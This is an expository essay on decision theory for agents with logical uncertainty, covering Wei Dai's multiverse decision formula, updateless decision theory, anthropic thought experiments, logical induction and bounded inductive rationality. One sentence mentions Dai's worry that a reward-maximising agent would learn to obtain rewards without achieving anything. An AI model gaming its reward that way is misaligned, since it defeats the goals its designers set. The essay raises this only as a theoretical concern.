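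Dai kept the equilibrium test in August because it also works where game theory is needed. But to apply it to identical programs, the agent must consider one instance switching while the others don't, which is a contradiction even without the rest of the multiverse. With the values above, identical programs that both choose option 2 pass the test, although they would get 10 instead of 6 if their program chose option 1.

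Finney's next example shows that these contradictory cases can still lead to a sensible answer. In his version of Newcomb's problem, a deterministic program makes the choice. The experimenter runs it until it chooses, puts $1 million in the closed box only if it took that box alone, then rewinds the program and runs it again for the real choice. The program can't tell which run it is in. Finney suggested that a 50% chance of causing the box to be filled might be enough to make even a causal decision theorist take only the closed box. Dai thought the program should consider itself to be both runs, and asked how it could otherwise calculate the payoff.

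His August formula provides a way. If both runs take only the closed box, the program gets $1,000,000. If only the first run switches to taking both boxes, the experimenter leaves the closed box empty and the second run takes only that box, so the program gets nothing. If only the second run switches, the program gets $1,001,000. The average of these two results is $500,500, which is less than $1,000,000, so taking only the closed box passes the test. If both runs take both boxes, the program gets $1,000. Switching just one run would raise the average to $500,500, so taking both boxes fails.

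### Choosing the impossible descriptions in advance

Dai included the impossible descriptions from the start, an approach Lipman had argued against. Lipman derived them from the agent's preferences, but Dai could hardly have done the same, because his agent needs the descriptions to form its preferences.

Lipman's objection that extra states overburden a poor reasoner is weaker here, because Dai's agent ranks only the strategies in $A$. The betting agent had only two strategies, however many descriptions there were. Dai's agent still needs a probability and a utility for each description, and Dai noticed that a full description of the multiverse seems to be infinitely long. He suggested using finite descriptions of the parts that the agent cares about or that affect the decision.

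That suggestion doesn't answer Lipman's objection that nothing determines which impossible states to include. The betting agent considered that the conjecture might be false but not that 0.7 × 6 might be 5, though both could be equally impossible. A description can be relevant to the decision and still contain an error that the agent should have noticed. Dai gives no rule for excluding such descriptions, although an agent could give them low probabilities.

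Lipman also objected that an agent can't have sensible preferences after learning something contradictory. Dai's agent doesn't need such preferences, because the formula applies at a single moment and has no rule for learning. But the utility function must still give a value to every description the agent might reach, including inconsistent ones. This is easier when descriptions are shorter. For example, "I abstain and receive nothing" has an obvious value if the description leaves out the computation that would have led the agent to bet.

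### Trading probability against utility

Dai noticed that the location probabilities and the utilities can compensate for each other, because only their product affects the result. In the betting example, the two moments at which the conjecture is true each have a probability of 0.5, and their payoffs are 10 and 2. If the probabilities were 0.25 and 0.75 and the payoffs were 20 and 4/3, the products would still be 5 and 1, and betting would still be worth 0.6. Dai concluded that nobody can say what the location probabilities should be without also saying what the utilities should be.

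This is a claim about anthropic reasoning, the attempt to draw conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer. In February 2001 Dai had already written that such reasoning can't exist apart from a decision theory, because a person might as well believe anything that has no effect on their actions. He developed the point in a message about one of Bostrom's thought experiments. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates the message to 13 August 2002, two days after the framework.

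In Bostrom's story, physicists have reduced the candidates for a theory of everything to two, T1 and T2, which look about equally plausible. T2 implies a trillion times as many observers as T1. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because T2 is about a trillion times more likely. The philosopher is relying on the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence for theories with more observers. Bostrom meant the story to show how implausible that assumption is.

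Dai turned the story into a decision. There is one physicist if T1 is true, and a trillion identical copies of that physicist if T2 is true. The experiment costs each copy $1. A physicist who skips it and assumes T2 loses $x$ dollars if T1 is true and nothing if T2 is true.

Let $L_1$ be how bad it is for one copy to lose a dollar, $L_N$ how bad it is for all $N$ copies to lose a dollar each, and $L_x$ how bad it is for one copy to lose $x$ dollars. We can think about the choice in two ways.

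A physicist who identifies with all the copies at once gives T1 and T2 a probability of 0.5 each. The experiment has an expected loss of $0.5L_1 + 0.5L_N$, and skipping it has an expected loss of $0.5L_x$. These are equal when $x$ satisfies $L_x = L_1 + L_N$.

A physicist who identifies with only one of the copies gives T1 some probability $q$. The experiment costs $L_1$ for certain, and skipping it has an expected cost of $qL_x$. For this physicist to be indifferent at the same $x$,

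$$q = \frac{L_1}{L_x} = \frac{L_1}{L_1 + L_N}$$

With nine copies instead of a trillion, the results are as follows.

| Nine identical losses are | $q$, the probability of T1 |
|---|---|
| Nine times as bad as one | 1/10 |
| Three times as bad as one | 1/4 |
| No worse than one | 1/2 |

The first row agrees with the self-indication assumption, and the last row ignores the number of observers. Dai thought that how to add up identical losses is a subjective value judgment, so the probability must also be subjective. He suggested that people find the philosopher absurd because few of them think a trillion identical losses are nearly a trillion times as bad as one.

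He then admitted that he had cheated a little by assuming that a copy's loss of $1 is equally bad whichever theory is true. If it isn't, the physicist can keep $q$ fixed and adjust the utility. The two ways of thinking then agree if a single copy's loss under T2 has a cost of

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,L_N$$

With $q$ = 1/2, this equals $L_N$, so a copy would have to consider the loss of its own dollar as bad as all trillion losses together. Dai found that completely unintuitive and ruled out 1/2. With infinitely many copies, the self-indication assumption makes both $q$ and the disutility of the loss zero, which he thought made no sense. That left him treating $q$ as a value judgment, which he called somewhat unsatisfactory but perhaps the best available answer.

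His reason for ruling out 1/2 applies only to people who think identical losses add up. For someone who thinks a trillion identical losses are no worse than one, $L_N$ equals $L_1$, and a probability of 1/2 has no strange consequences. This supports his broader conclusion, because even his argument against 1/2 depends on a value judgment.

Dai returned to the story in September 2009 in *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*. In this version, if the physicists wrongly assume T2, they build a power plant that explodes and kills someone. He compared the choice with the moral puzzle of whether to torture one person or put specks of dust in a vast number of eyes. He said he had gone back and forth between adjusting one's values to fit one's views about probability and doing the reverse. One commenter replied that morality should rest on beliefs about the world, not influence them. Another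 pointed out that anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption and maximises utility must accept a 50% chance of killing someone to save $1.

According to a third comment, the assumption may not give an answer. Suppose there are infinitely many theories, where the $n$th has a probability of $2^{-n}$ and implies $10^{12n}$ observers. Multiplying each theory's probability by its number of observers gives it a weight half a trillion times that of the theory before. The weights add up to infinity, so they can't be turned into probabilities.

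This freedom to trade probability for utility doesn't help the omniscient agent. If only $s^*$ is available, changing the probabilities and utilities changes every strategy's score by the same amount, so the strategies remain tied.

### From observer moments to programs

In April 2002, four months before he wrote down the formula, Dai discussed a model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in which an agent maximises rewards received from its environment. He worried that such an agent would learn to get rewards without achieving anything, as drug users do, and wanted a theory of agents with goals about the environment itself, including things they would never observe. His *Towards a New Decision Theory* of 2009 gives the agent such goals by treating the universe as a program and defining the agent's preferences over how that program runs.

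In the 2009 theory, the agent has a list of programs it cares about, $P_1, P_2, \dots$, any of which may describe the universe. Let $E$ be a list of complete histories, one for each program, and let $P_Y(E)$ be the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition gives to $E$ if the output is $Y$. The agent returns the output with the highest

$$\sum_E P_Y(E)\,U(E)$$

The formula is much shorter than the one from 2002 because it has no observer moments, location probabilities or consequence functions. Its agent is an algorithm, and its choice of output determines what happens wherever a program runs that algorithm on the same input. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai extends this to programs that run a different but logically equivalent algorithm. No instance can change its output alone, so the agent doesn't need an equilibrium test to deal with its own instances. Finney had recommended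 this for identical copies in 2002.

The theory also has no rule for updating probabilities on new information. In one of Dai's examples, the agent draws ten balls from an urn with five red and five white, and before each draw gives a probability that the ball is red. It aims for the best average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out. It should say 1/2 at first and 4/9 after drawing a red ball, as ordinary updating would recommend, but it finds these answers only by working out which outputs score best. Others later named the approach updateless decision theory.

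The location probability is now part of the utility function. In the betting example, the two moments at which the conjecture is true become two places where the same program runs the algorithm. The theory allows the utility of that history to be either the average or the total of the two payoffs. With the average, the bet is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 12 = 0.6, as before. With the total, it is worth 0.7 × 12 − 0.3 × 12 = 4.8. The agent bets in both cases, but if the loss were 20 instead of 12, the values would be −1.8 and 2.4, and only an agent that uses the total would bet.

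The proof of the tie carries over too. If the agent's intuition were perfect and always returned the histories that actually occur, $P_Y$ would be the same for every $Y$, and all outputs would score the same. The intuition therefore has to estimate both which mathematical statements are true and how the programs would run if the algorithm returned something it doesn't return.

Another of Dai's examples concerns whether an agent should act on what it has proved. The agent has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. If the agent's policy is to pay, it ends up with an average of 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050. If its policy is to refuse, it ends up with $100. Under the 2009 theory, the agent should therefore pay even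 after the coin has landed heads.

Commenters on the September 2009 post discussed a version that replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi. If the digit is 0, the predictor asks for $100, and if it is 1, the predictor pays $10,000 to agents that would have given the $100. Dai thought that an agent able to calculate the digit should refuse to pay when it finds a 0. If the digit were 1, he argued, the predictor's simulation of the agent would calculate a 1 and agree to pay, so the agent would win either way. Another commenter replied that the predictor wants to know what the agent would do if the digit were 0. An agent that refuses whenever it finds a 0 would therefore not get the $10,000.

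If that reply is right, an agent can benefit from a policy of giving weight to possibilities it has already refuted. In Dai's 2002 argument, an agent needs logical ignorance to compare its options. In this case, the agent can already compare them but would do better if it ignored some of its own calculations.

### The problems Dai listed in 2023

In September 2023 Dai listed seven unsolved problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (UDT is updateless decision theory). He was no longer sure that the theory was even on the right track. He thought academic philosophers might have taken more interest in it as a source of new puzzles than as a clear advance.

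Several of the problems concern parts of the 2002 formula that the later theory removed. The 2002 utility function depended on the observer moment, so an agent could care more about itself than about its copies. The 2009 theory's utility function cannot represent such values, although people seem to have them. Dai notes that these values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with them would want to change them.

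A question Finney asked in July 2002 shows why. He imagined someone about to be split into copies that would play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dai assumed that the copies would not care about each other, and agreed that the person should, if possible, commit before the copying to cooperate. With the prison sentences in Dai's own example, each copy would then serve one year instead of five. Without the commitment, each copy would have a reason to defect as soon as it existed. The person before the copying and the copies after it therefore want different things, even if none of them makes a mistake.

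Removing the location probabilities also left a problem. Dai asks whether different approaches to anthropic reasoning are just different preferences and, if so, where those preferences come from. In 2002 he had reluctantly accepted that they are just preferences because he couldn't find a better answer.

Other problems arise when agents with different decision theories meet. Suppose that most agents in a population are updateless, a few follow causal decision theory, and nobody can tell which are which. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. If nine in ten opponents are updateless and the prison terms are those in Dai's example, the updateless agents do better if they all cooperate than if they all defect. When they cooperate, they serve an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 years. The causal agents defect and serve an average of 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.725 years. Dai asks what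 the causal agents' better result implies, and says that game theory is generally more confusing for updateless agents than for causal ones.

Dai also lists the difficulty of commitment races, in which each agent tries to commit first so that the others have to adapt to it. For agents that predict each other by reasoning, being first can mean committing after less thought, before working out what the others will do. An agent might avoid this by choosing its policy as though it had not yet done certain calculations, as the commenter recommended for the digit of pi, but he says it isn't clear how to make the most obvious version of that idea work.

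The last two problems concern how the theory determines what an output would change. Updateless decision theory assumes that the agent can read its own source code, so that whether another agent's choice depends on its own is a well-defined mathematical question. People can't read their own source code, and Dai asks how they should reason about such connections. He also asks how to define the conditionals that the theory relies on, and whether any definition would lead to reasonable decisions. The 2002 formula had the same gap in its consequence functions, and in 2009 Dai assigned the task to the mathematical intuition. As far as he knew in 2023, nobody had a definitive solution to any of the seven problems.

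## Probabilities for mathematical statements one cannot settle

Dai's formulas of 2002 and 2009 both need probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent has neither proved nor refuted, but they don't include a way to find them. Savage had already raised this problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), with the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. His theory requires this person to compute the digit, even if the computation would cost more than the prize. The example led him to doubt, in a passage Lipman quotes, whether the theory could do without logical omniscience.

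### Coherence as far as the agent has reasoned

The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). Under the standard rules, if $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ must be at least as probable as $A$, so anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every digit of pi. Hacking weakened the rule so that it applies only to implications the person has worked out.

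The usual argument for the standard rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone who pays 40 cents for a bet that returns $1 if 8,051 is prime will lose, because 8,051 is 83 × 97. But only a bookmaker who knew the factors could be sure of winning. A loss that nobody involved can foresee is weak evidence of irrationality, so the argument supports Hacking's weaker rule better than the standard rules.

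Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with limited resources and assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements*, made the idea more exact. He limits the agent to a set of sentences and counts an implication only if it has a proof that stays within the set. The agent's probabilities need only be coherent relative to those proofs. Suppose the set contains "8,051 is prime" and statements about whether 2, 3 and 5 divide 8,051, but nothing about its factors, 83 and 97. The agent must then consider "3 does not divide 8,051" at least as likely as "8,051 is prime", but it may still think the number could be prime.

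A sensible agent could estimate the probability that 8,051 is prime instead of guessing. Near a large number $n$, about one number in $\ln n$ is prime, which is about one in nine near 8,051. Once the agent has checked that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide the number, the probability rises to about 0.42, because those checks eliminate most of the numbers that aren't prime. If the agent then learns that 83 × 97 = 8,051, the probability falls to zero. Gaifman's account emphasises that a person's probabilities change with what they are currently considering.

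But neither Hacking's rule nor Gaifman's requires the agent to use the 0.42. An agent that gave 0.01 or 0.99 would be just as coherent until it found the factors. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, make this objection to proposals like Hacking's, which leave open what the probabilities should be before anyone has found the proof. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, used probability and the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproven statements. He thinks some subjectivity is unavoidable in "semi-rigorous proofs", which would establish a theorem only with high probability.

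### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues judge the whole sequence of a reasoner's probabilities instead of those at one time. Each day, a slow deductive process proves more theorems, and the reasoner revises its probability for each statement. We can think of these probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.3 means that the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 30 cents.

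Traders can make money from the reasoner's mistakes. A trader is a rule that uses the day's prices to set how many shares of each statement to buy or sell. It is efficient if the number of steps it takes on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains don't, where "possible" means consistent with what the deductive process has proved so far. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the reasoner, and any sequence of prices that meets it is called a logical inductor.

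The digits of pi illustrate the criterion. The $n$th digit can be computed in polynomial time, so this example uses the much more remote digit in position $2^n$. Suppose that on day $n$ the reasoner prices a share that pays $1 if this digit is a 7 at 20 cents, and a trader sells one share. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, then after 1,000 sales the trader has received $200 and paid out about $100. After 10,000 sales its profit is about $1,000. The trader can limit its risk by keeping its stakes small and waiting for the deductive process to settle old bets before making new ones, so its profits grow without limit and the reasoner fails the criterion.

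A price that stayed at 5 cents would fail too, because another trader could profit by buying. The price must approach 10 cents, provided that no efficient method predicts these digits better than chance. If such a method existed, a trader could use it, and the reasoner's prices would have to reflect it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general version of this result for statements that look random to every efficient trader. The criterion therefore leads to the 10% that a sensible person would give the digit, whereas Hacking's and Gaifman's rules only permit it.

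*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same theory, requires a trader's purchases to be a continuous function of the prices, so that a tiny change in price can't cause a jump in what it buys. This requirement is needed because some statements refer to their own prices. An example is "The price of this statement today is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and a share is worth $1. Otherwise it is false and the share is worthless. A trader that bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would win at least 50 cents a day, whatever price the reasoner set. A continuous trader has to reduce its purchases to zero before it starts selling, so there is a price at which it does nothing. For statements like this one, a logical inductor's price approaches 50 cents.

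The main theorem is that a computer program can produce prices that meet the criterion. The program lists the efficient traders, limits each one's budget and combines their trades into one large trader, giving each a smaller weight than the one before. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing.

Many other properties follow from the criterion. Prices become coherent in the limit, so a proved theorem ends up at $1 and a refuted statement at $0. If the reasoner can recognise that "I output 1" and "I output 2" exclude each other, their prices eventually add up to no more than about $1, often long before the deductive process settles either statement. A statement that nobody can refute keeps a price above $0 even in the limit. This would help keep the standard formula from dividing by zero when an agent compares its options.

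### What the prices leave open

The criterion does not restrict a logical inductor's prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. A reasoner that gave Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 0.01 for the first million years and then followed their algorithm would still satisfy the criterion. They acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the limit or after an unspecified time, and that the algorithm uses resources inefficiently.

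*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, adds that the theory provides no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task. It also explains why a reasoner can't be expected to be perfectly coherent at every moment. Coherence requires obeying the laws of probability, which relate the probabilities of logically connected statements, and finding those connections takes computation.

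A decision-maker faces another difficulty. Suppose that each day an agent can take $5 or $10, and that it values the $10 option by dividing one price by another:

$$\frac{\text{price of "I take the \$10 and receive \$10"}}{\text{price of "I take the \$10"}}$$

Suppose the first price is a tenth of the second. The agent then expects only $1 from the $10 option and takes the $5, which makes both statements false and shares in either worthless. A trader can still profit by selling shares in the second statement and buying shares in the first. But if the second price starts at a tenth of a cent and halves every day, that trader earns less than a fifth of a cent in total, however long it trades. The criterion forbids only unlimited profits, so the five-and-ten problem can arise with prices as it did with proofs, and the agent may undervalue the $10 forever.

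An agent that occasionally chose at random would sometimes take the $10 and then lose money because of its mistaken price. Garrabrant knew of this remedy in 2017 but did not think a rational agent should have to randomise.

### Learning which options pay

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the problem by assigning no value to options the agent doesn't take. The agent faces a sequence of decisions. Each time, it chooses from a finite list of options, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and learns nothing about what reward the other options would have given. It tries only to get the highest reward in the current round.

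An example shows why the rewards of options the agent does not take are left out. Option $a_0$ pays 0.5. Option $a_1$ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses $a_0$ in this same decision, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a logically omniscient agent always takes the option worth more. If it takes $a_0$, then $a_1$ is worth 1 and it should have taken $a_1$. If it takes $a_1$, it gets 0 and should have taken $a_0$. So no such agent can exist. But the agent can never receive the 1 from $a_1$, because $a_1$ pays 0 whenever the agent takes it. An agent that only records the rewards it receives will find that $a_0$ is better.

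To choose well, the agent relies on hypotheses, which are rules that give a recommended option for each round and a promised reward for taking it. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions.

Its estimates must not be too high on average. If $e_t$ is its estimate in round $t$ and $r_t$ is its reward, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - r_t)$$

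must not stay above any positive number as $T$ grows.

It must also have evidence against any hypothesis that it keeps rejecting, where rejecting a hypothesis means giving an estimate lower than the hypothesis promises. The agent tests a hypothesis by following its recommendation. If the set of test rounds is $M$ and the hypothesis promises $p_t$, its record is

$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T}(r_t - p_t)$$

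An agent may reject a hypothesis infinitely often only if the hypothesis's record falls without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it, so a few disappointing tests are not enough.

Suppose that in round $t$ the agent can take either a known amount $x_t$ or a payoff equal to the binary digit of pi in position $2^t$. Suppose also that half of these digits are 1s, and that the agent can't predict them or choose its test rounds in a way that correlates with them. Three hypotheses would have roughly the following records.

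| Hypothesis | Average reward when tested | Record after 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Take $x_t$, promise $x_t$ | $x_t$ | 0 |
| Take the digit, promise 0.49 | 0.5 | +1 |
| Take the digit, promise 0.7 | 0.5 | −20 |

The agent may keep rejecting the third hypothesis, because that hypothesis's record keeps getting worse. It can reject the other two only finitely often, so its estimate must eventually be at least $x_t$ and at least 0.49. The same argument works for a promise of 0.499, or any number below one half, so in the limit the agent's estimate is at least the larger of $x_t$ and 0.5. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, the agent must earn that much. For example, if $x_t$ alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, the agent must earn at least 0.55 on average, which it can do only by nearly always taking the digit when $x_t$ is 0.3 and the sure amount when $x_t$ is 0.6.

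Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a computer can construct such an agent by auctioning off each decision. Every hypothesis has a supply of money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder determines the choice, pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance that adds up to an infinite amount over time, so even one with a bad record can eventually afford another test. But the total allowance per round shrinks to zero, so the average reward the agent loses by testing bad hypotheses also goes to zero.

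Their second theorem shows that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that considers every hypothesis computable within some time limit needs more time than that limit, but only slightly more. Two further theorems generalise the bet on pi. If an efficient method can identify an option that always pays at least some amount, the agent comes to earn at least that amount on average. If an option's payoffs look random to every method with the agent's computing power, the agent comes to earn at least their average.

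The last main theorem is about two such agents playing a game against each other. For any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, some pair of these agents will play as close to that pattern as we like. So a pair could learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma even though each agent cares only about the current round, but the theorem doesn't imply that every pair will. In Newcomb's problem, the agents learn to take only the closed box because they earn more in the rounds when they do.

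With this approach, an agent can value options without a theory of counterpossibles, but it must take an option to learn the reward, and it must face similar choices many times. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could determine the odds at which we should bet on a single conjecture, such as Goldbach's. Their agent converges to even odds on remote binary digits of pi, but it may start with any odds.

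### The printout of a digit of pi

All these methods concern what an agent can learn by calculating or by trying things. An agent in a multiverse may also have physical evidence about mathematics, such as Dai's printout of a digit of pi, which is wrong in 1% of branches. On seeing a 0, the self-regarding person raises their probability that the digit is 0 to 0.99, while the impartial one keeps it at 0.5, but both guess 0. In his message, Dai calculates when the two would bet alike and when they wouldn't.

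Let $m$ be the person's measure before seeing the printout. Suppose that a correct guess is worth 1 and a wrong guess costs $L$, and that the person may also decline to guess. The self-regarding person who sees a 0 values guessing 0 at

$$0.99 - 0.01L$$

The impartial person counts everyone who sees a 0. If the digit is 0, they have measure $0.99m$ and all win. If the digit is 1, they have measure $0.01m$ and all lose. Guessing 0 is therefore worth

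$$0.5 \times 0.99m - 0.5 \times 0.01m\,L$$

Both people should guess when $L$ is below 99. They make the same decision at every stake despite their different probabilities, because the impartial person's measures have the same effect on the decision as the self-regarding person's updated probability.

Dai warned that an impartial person who also updated to 0.99 would count the evidence twice. The value of guessing would be $0.99 \times 0.99m - 0.01 \times 0.01m\,L$, which is positive for any penalty $L$ below 9,801. At a penalty of 1,000, this person would guess, although the other two would decline.

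The agreement depends on assuming that harm to twice the measure is twice as bad. Someone who thinks identical gains and losses count the same however many copies have them would value guessing at $0.5 - 0.5L$ and decline whenever $L$ is above 1. Dai found the impartial person's reasoning strange and doubted that any human could practise it in daily life.

Yudkowsky (2003), the AI researcher whose message had prompted Dai's example, replied that an impartial person can apply Bayes's rule without counting the evidence twice. Whichever digit is correct, 99% of observers see it and 1% see the other. If everyone guesses the digit they see, $0.99m$ win and $0.01m$ lose, and a person who sees a 0 learns nothing that changes those totals. The value of the policy is therefore $0.99m - 0.01m\,L$, which does not depend on the probability assigned to either digit. This is double Dai's figure because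 Yudkowsky includes the observers who see a 1 as well as those who see a 0.

A logical inductor thus supplies the kind of probabilities that Dai's impartial person gives to mathematical statements. An agent that evaluates whole policies, as in Dai's later theory, may not need these probabilities for some decisions.

### Probabilities over all of arithmetic

A multiverse description involves far more than one digit. Philosophers have long wanted a single assignment of probabilities to every sentence of a language rich enough for science. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) lists desirable properties for such an assignment and proves that some assignments have all of them. But according to Garrabrant and colleagues, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that this proposal has no computable approximation.

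*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) explains why such proposals fail. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted the language to be rich enough to state scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities to be accessible, ideally computable. The paper shows that these aims conflict for any language that includes arithmetic.

One source of the conflict is a condition that Gaifman introduced in 1964. It says that the probability that some number has a property is the limit of the probabilities that one of the numbers up to $n$ has it:

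$$P(\exists x\,\psi(x)) = \lim_{n \to \infty} P(\psi(0) \text{ or } \psi(1) \text{ or} \ldots \text{or } \psi(n))$$

This is a strong condition, even though checking every number seems to amount to checking more and more of them. Let $\psi(x)$ say that $x$ is a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. A finite calculation settles whether there is a counterexample up to $n$, so a reasoner that is certain of everything provable gives that statement a probability of 0 or 1. The limit as $n$ grows is then also 0 or 1, so the reasoner knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is true even if it has no proof. Mercier and colleagues extend the argument to every sentence of arithmetic, so the probability of each one equals its truth value.

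The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true arithmetic sentences. So no formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities either, which is a much stronger limitation than being uncomputable. Mercier and colleagues also show that a common modelling choice has the same effect. If every model of the language contains only the same countable list of named objects, Gaifman's condition follows.

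The weaker theory drops both assumptions. In it, every provable statement has probability 1, and the probabilities of two statements add up if one can prove that they exclude each other. One can build such an assignment by going through all the sentences in order and accepting each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. The accepted sentences get probability 1 and the others 0. A weighted mixture of several such assignments has intermediate probabilities, which evidence can change.

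A computer can approximate these probabilities by repeatedly revising its guesses. The guesses eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues show that this approach can't do better, and they consider such probabilities useless for beings with finite time.

The theory is too weak to settle every truth, but it settles too much to model the uncertainty of Dai's agent. It can prove what each digit of pi is, so every statement about a particular digit still has probability 0 or 1. The reasoner is logically omniscient in the ordinary sense and can be unsure only of statements that its axioms don't settle. A logical inductor approaches probabilities of this kind in the limit. It is useful for modelling ignorance because the only prices it can compute are those at finite stages, which break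 the rules of probability.

### Descriptions of whole multiverses

Even an agent with unlimited time would need starting probabilities for multiverse descriptions. *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (Dai, 2009) argues that no choice is fully general. The usual candidate comes from Ray Solomonoff, who combined all computable ways of predicting a sequence and gave simpler ones more weight. Dai thought that a universal distribution should also cover uncomputable universes and should not give an absurdly low probability to anything with a short description.

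For any well-defined distribution $P$, there is a first object, in alphabetical order, to which $P$ gives a probability below one divided by a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. This description is short, so a universal distribution should give the object a higher probability than $P$ does. Therefore, no well-defined distribution is universal.

Yudkowsky answered that Solomonoff's distribution is meant to predict about as well as any computable method, even if the universe is uncomputable. The distribution is a mixture in which each computable method has a fixed share, so on the standard measure of accuracy it can fall behind any one of them by only a finite amount. Dai replied with an uncomputable adversary that works out which symbol the mixture gives the higher probability and always produces the other. The rule "always guess 0" then makes more correct guesses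 than the mixture, and its lead grows without limit. Yudkowsky thought that the mixture's probabilities would stay so close to one half that it would lose little on the standard measure. But an agent that has to act on its best guess would still keep losing, and if every consistent universe exists, some presumably contain such an adversary. Tegmark's later restriction to computable structures would exclude it.

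Demski questioned whether short descriptions should always get a high probability. If not, Dai's argument loses its force, but the agent needs another basis for its starting probabilities.

Logical induction comes closest to supplying the probabilities that Dai's formula needs, if the agent uses the finite descriptions he suggested. A logical inductor will assign a probability to a description such as "This program outputs 2, and the universes that contain it hold 4 units of value", once it is written in a formal language. The probabilities of rival descriptions might not add up to 1 on the day of the choice, but the agent could rescale them. It has no similar fix for two other problems. Logical induction guarantees nothing about the probabilities on that day, and they are unreliable for descriptions that include an act the agent doesn't take. Some descriptions may also contain statements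 that the axioms neither prove nor disprove, and the probabilities of those statements will stay between 0 and 1 forever.

Bounded inductive rationality does not assign probabilities to descriptions, and whether an agent can do without them depends on what it values. An agent that cares about its own universe can observe its rewards there, and over many similar decisions it could learn which hypotheses to trust. An impartial agent cares about a total across all universes, which it never observes, so it cannot check a hypothesis's predictions against the actual total.
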